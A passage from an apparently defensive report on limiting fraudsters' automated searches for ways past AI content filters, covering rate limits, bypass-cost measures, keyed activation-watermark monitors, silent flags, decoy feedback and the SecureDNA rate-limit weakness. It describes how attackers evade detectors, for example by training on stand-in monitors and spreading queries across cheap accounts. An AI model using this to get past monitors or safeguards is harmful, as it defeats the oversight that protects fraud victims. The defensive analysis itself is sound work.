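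Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who say they lost their accounts after going through the ID check. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. OpenAI admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some approved users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Checks raise the price of an account, but people can still buy one. DomainTools found TikTok accounts for sale that the seller said had already passed China's real-name registration.

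### A worked design from DNA screening

SecureDNA, a free system for companies that make synthetic DNA, faces the same problem as a filter operator. It compares each order with a secret database of dangerous sequences. Anyone who could query it without limit might learn which sequences it recognises. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it limits queries:

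1. The DNA maker splits an order into short overlapping stretches, some only 30 letters long, and disguises each one mathematically.
2. Several key servers each apply their part of a secret key to the disguised stretch, without learning what it is.
3. The maker combines their replies into a code and sends the code to the database.
4. The database reports whether the code matches a hazard.

Nobody can compute a code without the key servers, so the servers can count every query. They are meant to answer a DNA maker's queries only as fast as it could plausibly be making DNA. Baum and colleagues expect a modest set of servers to handle several trillion letters a year, more than all the world's DNA makers need. Even at that speed, trying all 4³⁰ (about a billion billion) possible stretches of 30 letters would take over 100,000 years.

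The limit is effective because honest use is physically limited and the search space is enormous. The database checks for exact matches, so a near miss doesn't reveal that a hazard is close. A text filter has neither advantage, because honest customers differ hugely in how much they write and a few dozen well-chosen queries may be enough to get past it.

SecureDNA ties its rate limit to a digital certificate held by the DNA maker, not by the maker's customers. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, studied the code and found a weakness in this design. The servers added up each certificate token's queries over the previous 24 hours and compared the total with a limit written in the token. But the makers issued the tokens themselves, so they could write in almost any limit and create as many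 tokens as they wanted, in effect giving themselves unlimited free accounts.

The SecureDNA team replied that it relies mainly on monitoring and on its power to revoke certificates, and that its servers now enforce limits of their own. Sherman and colleagues also showed that a corrupted key server could pose as an honest DNA maker and use up that maker's allowance. The SecureDNA team fixed this in the next version with about five lines of code. The strength of a rate limit depends on how well the operator controls who can create an identity and who can use it.

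Baum and colleagues also found that honest users can look like searchers. In a test on real orders, the system denied 0.41% of genes, and many of the denials seemed to come from a single customer ordering numerous variants of one gene. To handle such cases, SecureDNA uses an exemption token, which a biosafety officer issues to an authorised laboratory. The token works only with a physical security device and lists the sequences that the laboratory may order, so everything else is still screened. An AI provider could similarly limit a registered security trainer's exemption to clients who have agreed to receive its test emails.

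When identities are cheap and nobody can raise their price, a designer can base the limit on something else. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a web standard that measures whether adverts lead to purchases. Each browser gives out only a limited amount of information about its user, and an attacker with many web domains could use up that allowance and leave none for honest advertisers. *Big Bird* caps how many sites can draw on the allowance after each user action, such as a click. The damage an attacker can do then grows with the number of real user actions he can attract, however many domains he owns. An AI provider might similarly count queries by payment card or registered business, which cost more to obtain in bulk than logins.

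### Counting blocked queries instead of all queries

A limit on query volume has to leave room for the heaviest honest users, who send more queries than an efficient searcher needs. The automated attacker in the Beam experiment often needed no more than 30 queries, which many people send on an ordinary working day. If a provider allows 200 queries a day, the searcher can pursue several goals in a morning and stay well under the limit.

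A limit on blocked queries is much tighter, because searchers have many blocked queries and most other people have few. The table compares a limit of 200 queries a day with a rule that pauses an account for the rest of the day after its fifth block.

| User | Queries wanted per day | Share blocked | Effect of the 200-query limit | Effect of the five-block limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 30 | 1% | None | Almost never pauses the account |
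| Marketer testing slogans | 1,000 | 0.1% | Stops four-fifths of the work | Pauses the account about one day in 270 |
| Novelist writing about fraud | 100 | 10% | None | Pauses the account after about 50 queries |
| Searcher with a 0.1% success rate | As many as possible | 99.9% | Allows 200 tries | Allows 5 tries |

The five-block limit cuts the searcher's tries to a fortieth and hardly affects the marketer. It harms the novelist, and would also harm a fraud investigator or someone selling loans. The harm also grows with the number of queries. A company that sends 10,000 queries a day and has 1% of them blocked would reach its fifth block after about 500 queries.

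If the provider allowed large customers more blocks in proportion to their total queries, a searcher could get extra tries by sending harmless queries, which also slows down the block-counting test. A fixed limit prevents this. As a compromise, the provider could set a fixed limit for new accounts and a proportional one for verified businesses, whose accounts are harder for a searcher to replace.

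Cheap accounts weaken either limit. At five tries a day per account, a search that needs 1,000 tries takes 200 days with one account or one day with 200 accounts. At $0.30 each, the 200 accounts cost $60. A fraudster who can wait 20 days needs only ten accounts, which cost $3.

### Measuring safeguards by the effort they demand

Tests of safeguards usually report the share of attacks that succeed, which gives little indication of how much effort an attacker would need. Two measures from 2026 are meant to quantify that effort.

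In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of finding a reusable bypass, which they define as a method that succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. They tested whether four leading models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, using 1,000 randomly combined methods and 500 that experts put together.

| Model | Reusable bypasses among 1,000 random methods | Among 500 expert methods | Cost of finding one by random search |
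|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a lower bound |

The cost varied by more than a factor of a hundred across the four models. An attacker stopped by one company can go to another, so the lowest price on the market is the one that matters. He can also spread the cost of a reusable bypass over many messages. If a $58 method worked for 1,000 fraudulent emails before the provider closed the gap, it would add less than six cents to the cost of each.

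The dollar figures apply to a searcher who picks methods at random. Experts found reusable bypasses in 77% of their attempts on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% for random search. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, the kind most like a bandit search, and it didn't cover fraud. Providers have worked hardest to block help with weapons and cyberattacks, so Timm and colleagues expect a model that fails there to be weak elsewhere too. A model that passes may still help with fraud, for example by writing a convincing letter from a fake bank.

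Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the protected model instead of dollars, because each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and step in. A failed attack scores zero. A successful one scores:

score = 1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

Here K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. An attack that succeeds on the first call scores 1, one that succeeds after using half the allowed calls scores 0.95, and one that needs them all scores 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average score over all requests. In tests on three small open models, it was 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points below the ordinary success rate for one repeated attack and 3.4 to 12 points below for another. For a method that makes only one call, the two rates are the same by definition.

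Menon and Cheng chose the size of the discount themselves, and it is mild. In one of their attacks, which rewords a request in response to the model's answers, the cost-aware rate is exactly 80% of the ordinary rate on all three models. Every success therefore received the largest possible discount, so the score can't be used to tell which successes came early. The number of calls is more useful, because a provider could put it into the cost formula with its own account prices and ban rates to see whether an attack that does well in a laboratory would be worth paying for.

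### Where an AI provider's limits end

None of these limits affects someone who runs a model on his own computer, as the researchers in the German phishing study did. He has no account to lose, so a and b are both zero.

Someone testing persuasive messages still has to reach people, and the services that deliver messages can limit how many he reaches. Mail services, for example, keep a record of each sending address, domain and server. A new sender has no record, so some services accept only a few messages from it or put them in the junk folder. Complaints from recipients damage a sender's record.

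Whether a ban stops a fraudster depends on how many people he can reach before he loses the account. In the calculation based on Heiding and colleagues' figures, an email with a 10% click rate earned about $0.32 per recipient. At that rate, a sender who pays $20 for an account needs to reach about 63 people to break even. If the service bans him after 50, he loses money on every account unless he finds a lure that earns more. If an account costs $0.30, he makes a profit after one recipient.

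The same limit makes testing lures more expensive. Trying ten lures on 50 people each takes 500 deliveries. If each account reaches 50 people, the test uses ten accounts, which together cost $3 at the low price and $200 at the high one. Comparing just two lures by payments instead of clicks would take about 6,000 deliveries and 120 accounts, or $2,400 at the high price.

Instead of building a reputation, fraudsters can hijack an account that people already trust, as happened with the air force recruiter whose colleagues trusted her stolen Facebook account. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* say that account verification and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, can greatly reduce such takeovers but add some friction for honest users. X uses a lighter check. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove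 Their Humanness* (2026) reports that accounts the platform suspects of being spam bots have to pass a test designed to show that a real person is using them. The test is a nuisance for someone with thousands of automated accounts, though they may be able to pay people to take it.

On advertising platforms, verification can make a lost account expensive to replace. The high-trust Google accounts that DomainTools found would be an example. But this expense deters misuse only if the platform is willing to close accounts. If a small advertiser on Meta could collect eight fraud flags before Meta blocked it, as the company's internal documents indicate, each flag cost the advertiser at most an eighth of the price of replacing the account.

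### The payment as a bottleneck

A fraudster who has passed every filter and persuaded a victim still has to collect the money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues traced spam advertising from the emails through the web addresses and hosting to the sale, and made more than 100 purchases to see who processed the payments. A handful of banks handled the card payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in their study. Spammers could easily replace web addresses, but only a few banks would serve them.

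Testing messages does little to overcome this bottleneck, because a well-written email doesn't stop a bank from closing a merchant's account. The fraudster could test payment channels the way he tests lures, but he has far fewer to choose from. Each test also takes much longer, and when a channel closes he may lose the money still in it.

The 2011 result applies to sellers who took card payments for goods. A gang that steals passwords needs no merchant account, and an investment scammer can ask for cryptocurrency or a bank transfer. A bank transfer still needs a receiving account, so banks can limit new accounts, delay large first payments to strangers, and freeze accounts that several victims have reported. The delays also hold up honest people paying a builder or buying a car. Cryptocurrency gives banks fewer chances to intervene, mainly when the victim first buys it.

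## Withholding, delaying and changing the feedback

Rate limits reduce the number of answers a searcher can get, but an operator can also make each answer less useful. A bandit algorithm improves only if its rewards are informative, arrive in time to act on, and stay true long enough to exploit, and defenders can interfere with all three conditions.

### A detector that gives no answer

When a filter refuses a request, the user learns that this wording failed. A *silent flag* records the suspicion but leaves the reply unchanged, so the user can't tell that the request was flagged. However, the user also gets the harmful text. Silent flags therefore suit cases where the operator can still act afterwards, for instance by closing the account or warning a mail service.

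Silence is little help if the attacker has a copy of the detector. Many text monitors are free to download, and an attacker can practise on one at home until a message passes. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, designed a detector with a secret key to prevent this. It works in three steps:

1. The provider uses the key to pick a random direction in the space of the model's internal activations.
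2. The provider trains the model further, so that its activations point in this direction when it writes something harmful and away from it otherwise.
3. When the model answers a user, the provider measures how closely the activations match the direction and flags the response if the match is above a threshold.

An attacker who knows the method can build his own detector, but it will have a different key and test for a different direction.

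The team tested the detector on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless responses. They used two versions of an automated attack that repeatedly rewrote harmful requests. The first was designed only to get a harmful answer, and the second was also designed to evade a stand-in for the real detector. The table shows the share of harmful responses that escaped detection.

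| Detector | Secret key | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack trained on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, reads text | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | No | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation monitor | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Yes | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the key more than halves the evasion rate. But an attacker can choose whichever version of the attack works better, and the simpler version worked better against the keyed detector. When the attacker uses the better version against each detector, the key lowers the evasion rate from around 90% to 68%, which is a useful improvement but still lets most harmful responses evade detection.

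Practising on several stand-in detectors didn't help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate messages, only 16 evaded four detectors with different keys. Six of those 16 also evaded a fifth detector, about the same rate as for messages developed against a single stand-in. However, 16 messages are too few for a precise estimate.

The attacker gets no feedback from the real detector, so his hundredth message is no more likely to escape detection than his first. One escape is enough for someone who wants a single harmful answer, but a fraudster who wants to keep his account has to avoid being flagged every time. If each response has a 68% chance of escaping and the chances are independent, he has a 2% chance of getting ten harmful responses without a flag. But the chances may not be independent: Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses set off the detector only weakly whatever the key, and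 a fraudster who happened to ask for that kind of text could escape repeatedly.

The extra training lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers make no claim about attackers who can query the detector, so the operator must also avoid revealing the detector's verdicts in other ways.

### What a ban gives away

An operator who acts on a flag reveals something about it. If a provider closes flagged accounts immediately, an attacker can test twenty variants of a message from separate accounts and see which stay open. At the prices used earlier, twenty accounts cost $6 at $0.30 each or $400 at $20 each, compared with $0.20 for twenty queries to a filter that returns its decisions.

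Closing accounts in weekly batches makes the feedback less informative. If an account has sent forty variants of a message, the fraudster can't tell from its closure which ones the detector flagged. Batching also slows a fraudster who bases each new wording on the last verdict, since each step takes a week instead of minutes. But the fraudster can keep using the account until it is closed.

*The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* summarises a model of this contest by Tao Stein, Erdong Chen and Karan Mangla, from their paper on Facebook's defences. The cycle has four phases: attack, detection, defence and mutation. In the defence phase, the attack no longer works. Mutation begins once the attacker notices this and starts looking for a way around the defence. A platform can prolong the defence phase by showing a suspected phisher his own messages as if it had delivered them,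 while hiding them from everyone else. The phisher gets no replies, but that could also mean his lure is weak. The trick fails if he controls one of the receiving accounts and can see that nothing arrives.

Random answers offer limited protection. Suppose a filter randomly gives the wrong answer one time in five. An attacker who submits the same message five times and goes with the majority will be right 94% of the time, so the randomness only makes the search about five times as long. If the wrong answers also let messages through, they do direct harm, because an attacker can resend a blocked message unchanged until it passes.

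Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a defence less secure than a deterministic version of it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible when the attacker knows how the defence works. With a secret key, the operator picks the direction at random once and then keeps it, so the same response always gets the same score and submitting repeated copies doesn't average out the randomness.

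### False rewards

A defender who can alter the rewards can do more than slow the learner down. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies the reverse case, in which an attacker alters the rewards to harm honest companies that use bandit algorithms. In the paper's model, the attacker sees each choice the learner makes and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it.

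In one simulation, an epsilon-greedy learner chose between two options. Without interference, it picked the worse option in 6 of 10,000 rounds. When the interferer lowered the rewards of the better option, it picked the worse one in 9,994. A UCB learner was just as vulnerable and chose the better option only twice in ten million rounds.

Total interference grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because after a few bad results the learner almost stops choosing the better option, which leaves few rewards to falsify. Raising the rewards of the worse option instead would take far more interference, because the learner would choose it nearly every time. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the result to every algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, including those designed for hostile conditions. The interferer can steer such a learner to any option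 in nearly all rounds, while the average interference per round shrinks towards zero.

An AI provider can't change the feedback a fraudster gets from his audience, because it never sees who clicks. A mail service can create false clicks by opening the links in suspicious emails. It could use them to steer the fraudster towards a lure it already blocks, though it would be wrong to steer him towards a weak lure that still reaches people. If the blocked version appears to get a 15% click rate and the best of the others gets 10%, a bandit algorithm will move most of the mail to the blocked version.

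False clicks can also slow a search when the service doesn't know which lure is best. A fraudster normally needs about 270 recipients per lure to tell a click rate of 3.9% from one of 10%. If the service opened the links in half of all copies, the fraudster would see rates of about 52% and 55% and would need about 4,200 recipients per lure.

Both calculations assume that fraudsters cannot tell false clicks from real ones. Fraudsters have some practice at this, because most modern phishing sites use *cloaking*, showing a harmless page to visitors that look like security software. Any site that can recognise such visitors can also exclude their clicks from the count.

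Decoy replies work on the same principle. An automated "victim" can answer a scam email, ask questions for a week and never pay. If enough of a fraudster's replies come from decoys, he can no longer judge a lure by its replies and has to wait for payments. In the earlier example with two lures, relying on payments raised the number of recipients needed from 50 per lure to about 3,000. False passwords typed into a phishing page force the gang to test each one, and the real company may learn from the failed logins where the gang is connecting from. The bandit studies tested their learners only in theory and simulation, so it is uncertain how much decoys would disrupt a real fraudster's search.

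A company can also make real stolen passwords useless. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a project with a large financial company whose customers were often targeted by phishing. Many phishing pages loaded images from the company's own servers, so the company could see the requests and often match them to customers. This method covered about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the company, and the project protected tens of thousands of accounts.

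The phisher still sees the visit and receives the password, so he doesn't learn that the lure has stopped earning money until he tries to log in. His ranking of lures by clicks is still correct, but the clicks no longer earn him anything. On average, a fraudulent transaction followed the victim's visit by 5.2 days, which gives a company time to act, though the fastest came within an hour.

### What delay costs each side

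Late rewards do limited damage to a learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that when success rates are constant, delay only adds to regret, by an amount that depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) describes this additive effect as well established for the standard bandit problem.

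Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 emails a day and each result arrives after three days. He sends 3,000 emails before he learns anything. If he divides them equally among the ten lures from UC San Diego Health, he gets about 550 fewer clicks than if he had sent only the best lure. That loss is less than 2% of the clicks the best lure would have brought in a campaign of 100,000 emails, but 35% in a campaign of 5,000.

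Delay is more damaging when an opponent can change the rewards at will. In that case, delay multiplies Joulani and colleagues' bound on regret. If the bound normally grows with the square root of the number of trials, having 99 results outstanding makes it ten times as large. Actual losses may be smaller, but a defender can expect delay to be more effective when combined with frequent changes to the rewards.

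Waiting to close an account or block a website also harms the people those measures are meant to protect. In Oest and colleagues' data, the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security services detected it after nearly nine hours, by which time 63% of its victims had visited. Browser warnings then made the attacks less than half as effective within two hours, and at least 90% less effective after about seven. A defender who delayed the warnings to hide how the site was detected would leave people without that protection while they were still visiting the site.

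Delay also hides only the operator's verdict. The attacker still receives clicks and replies on time, some of them from people who got the message because the operator waited. When an account is already sending fraud to the public, it is usually better to block the messages immediately and hide the reason. Delay makes more sense while an attacker is still testing a filter and hasn't sent the text to anyone.

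### When the best variant keeps changing

A learner who relies on past results assumes that they still hold. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) calculated what happens when success rates change. They let each variant's rate change in any way, provided the total change over the campaign is at most V. Each step from one trial to the next adds the largest change in any variant's rate to this total. If a retrained filter cuts one variant's pass rate from 90% to 20% and changes no other variant's rate by more, that adds 0.7.

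For K variants and T trials, no algorithm can guarantee a regret lower than about:

C × (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. The regret here is relative to someone who always knows which variant is currently best.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains the bound with an example in which a campaign is divided into periods. In each period, one variant is slightly better than the others, which are all equal, and the best variant may change when the next period begins. If the periods are just too short for the learner to identify the best variant reliably, it loses reward by exploring in every period and never benefits from the exploration.

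The learner also has to choose how much old data to use. Including older results reduces the effect of chance, but those results may no longer hold. Sending a hundred times as many messages multiplies the worst-case regret by about 10 if success rates are constant, and by about 22 if they change but V is fixed. If V grows in proportion to the number of messages, the worst-case regret does too, and the average loss per message does not shrink.

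This assumes the changes are as unhelpful to the learner as possible. Making a filter stricter by the same amount for every variant would use up some of V without changing which variant is best. An update disrupts a search only if it blocks the variants that currently get through.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly real attacks change and whether a filter can keep up. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

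The team then retrained the detector every week, adding new requests to its training data and treating the detector's own labels for them as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining this way worked as well as having people label every request.

Self-training depends on jailbreaks changing gradually, because the detector has to recognise most new ones before it can learn from them. To catch completely new jailbreaks, the researchers built a second system that combines a suspicious prompt with questions already known to be harmful and checks whether the model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the self-trained detector but found some that the detector had missed.

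The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who does adapt could undermine self-training, because every harmful message that gets through enters the training data labelled "harmless". A large number of these could teach the detector to accept similar messages. An operator can reduce this risk by having people check a sample, or by using victims' reports to correct the labels.

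A weekly update does little against someone who needs only twenty queries and can make them in an afternoon. It is much more effective when combined with a limit on failed queries. Suppose an attacker needs 30 failed queries to find a way through, and the provider pauses each account for the rest of the day after five blocked queries. With one account, the search takes six days, which leaves one day to exploit the result before the next update. With six accounts, the search takes one day, and the attacker has six days to exploit the result. This assumes that the update blocks whatever the attacker found, since otherwise he can keep using it.

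### Messages that expire

Removing a message is the most drastic change a defender can make to its success rate. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) studies learning when options disappear, as online adverts do when a budget runs out or a season ends. New adverts keep replacing the old ones, so the learner can never stop exploring, and its average regret can't fall to zero.

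They worked out how much this costs when click rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even a learner who knows an advert's true rate after one showing can average at most:

√L / (1 + √L)

where L is the average number of showings before an advert expires. That is 91% for a lifetime of 100 showings and 99% for 10,000. Real learners do worse because they need many showings to estimate each rate. In simulations with 1,000 adverts and short lifetimes, UCB1 did about as badly as choosing at random, since it spent nearly all its time exploring.

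A simpler rule worked much better. It tries each new advert a limited number of times, drops the advert as soon as it can no longer reach a set standard, and otherwise shows it until it expires. A fraudster could use the same rule, accepting the first lure that is good enough. *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits* (2019) found that learners also gain by not testing options that are about to expire. This requires knowing when options will expire, so a defender should avoid removing messages on a predictable schedule.

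For a single campaign, let n be the number of recipients used for testing and L the total number reached before removal. Then, if L is greater than n:

gain from testing = (winner's click rate / average click rate − 1) × (1 − n/L)

The first bracket is the winner's advantage over an average variant, and the second is the share of recipients who can still benefit from it. The table applies the formula to two examples from earlier sections, the ten workplace lures tested on 50 people each and ten similar marketing messages tested on 4,000 people each.

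| Recipients reached before removal | Gain with ten very different lures (n = 500) | Gain with ten similar messages (n = 40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | None, test unfinished |
| 1,000 | 68% | None, test unfinished |
| 5,000 | 122% | None, test unfinished |
| 50,000 | 135% | 2% |
| 500,000 | 136% | 9% |

Removing a campaign after 5,000 recipients therefore makes it pointless to test small differences in wording so thoroughly, but it hardly reduces the value of testing very different lures. To reduce that value, a defender has to act within the first thousand or so recipients.

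Measured lifetimes of scam sites and domains vary widely, partly because researchers time different things. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing web addresses every half hour after they were detected. The sites lasted a median of 5.5 more hours and a mean of 54. Sites imitating the US Postal Service had a median of 1.8 hours. *INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average. Reporting them made little difference, possibly because the companies that register domains already receive lists of suspicious ones. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) found a median lifetime of 118 days for domains in scam text messages, which it attributes to scammers re-registering the same names.

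Averages also obscure the most harmful attacks. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and one campaign lasted more than eight months. Lee and colleagues found that sites whose appearance changed more than a hundred times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with about two hours for those that changed least. The changes may have helped these sites avoid detection, but sites that last longer also have more time to change.

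*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes high-volume senders that sent all their phishing emails within 30 minutes. Few results would arrive in time for such a sender to change its mix of messages, so it would have to learn from one campaign to the next.

If a lure works and its website then disappears, the fraudster can send the same lure with a new link. The relevant L is then the number of people the lure reaches across all his sites, which may be far more than he could reach during any one site's lifetime. What he learned loses its value only if mail services recognise the lure and its rewordings, or recipients become wary of it. An AI provider can do little to bring about either once the text has left its system.

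### Reasons and appeals

A silent detector also flags some harmless conversations, and those users never learn that they were flagged. If they were refused instead, they would at least know there was something to complain about. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detection can become opaque surveillance, and that a provider also needs transparency, due process and oversight.

A provider can be open about most of its system, including its rules, its monitoring for violations, and what may happen to a flagged account. Aremu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key, so publishing the method doesn't defeat their design. When the provider closes an account, it can say which rule the user broke and roughly when, without identifying the message that led to the flag.

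An appeal gives a searcher more feedback, because he learns whether the provider stands by its decision. But the provider can make that feedback harder to get by having a person review the account's whole history and by making an identity check part of the appeal, as Anthropic does with some flagged users.

False rewards are harder to defend than silence. An advertiser who pays per click would pay for clicks the platform invented, and an honest business might change its products because of them. Platforms should therefore reserve false rewards for accounts with strong evidence of fraud, and never charge for them. People can't appeal against something they don't know about, so an independent reviewer should regularly check a sample of these accounts and of the silent flags.
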